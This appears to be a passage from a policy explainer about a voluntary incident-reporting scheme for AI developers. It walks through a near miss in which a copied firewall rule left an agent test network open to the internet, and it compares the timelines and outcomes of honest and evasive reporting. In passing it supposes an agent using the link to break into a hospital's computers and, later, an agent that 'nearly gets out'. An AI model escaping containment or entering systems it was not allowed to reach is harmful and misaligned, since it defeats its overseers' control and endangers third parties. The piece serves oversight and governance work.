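| Wednesday | Sends the custodian half a page on what it knows, and gets a dated receipt | It waits until a reporter calls the following week, and loses some or all of the reduction in fines |
| Day 10 | Discovers that the link had been open for three weeks, not three days, and corrects its notice | It knows about the three weeks and leaves them out |
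| Day 20 | Shows an independent reviewer that it has repaired the network, and restarts the tests | It restarts them before the review |
| Day 30 | Sends the full report, with a separate page stating the fault and the promised repair | It describes the fault too vaguely, and gets no final receipt |

The full report states that an engineer had copied a firewall rule from another project, where agents needed internet access, and that nobody was assigned to read alerts at weekends. The separate page, which is much shorter, states that the practice network was open to the internet and that by day 60 the developer will be testing every network automatically before an agent starts work.

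On day 35 the custodian privately asks other developers to check for copied firewall rules. Two find the same fault and report it. On day 120 the custodian publishes a lesson based on all three reports, with advice on checking networks and having staff respond to alerts at weekends. The lesson names nobody, though people at each company can probably guess the other two.

If the logs had shown on day 10 that another agent had used the link two weeks earlier to enter a hospital's computers, the developer would have had an incident as well as a near miss. It would have had to tell the hospital and follow any reporting laws that applied, and the hospital could have sued, using the logs as evidence. The developer's first notice would still have stayed out of court, because the developer was honest about what it knew when it wrote the notice.

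A year later, another engineer copies the same rule, the automatic test fails to catch it, and an agent nearly gets out again. The developer can report this near miss and keep the privilege, but it will pay any fine in full. If it doesn't report and an auditor finds the link, it will have no receipt to show.
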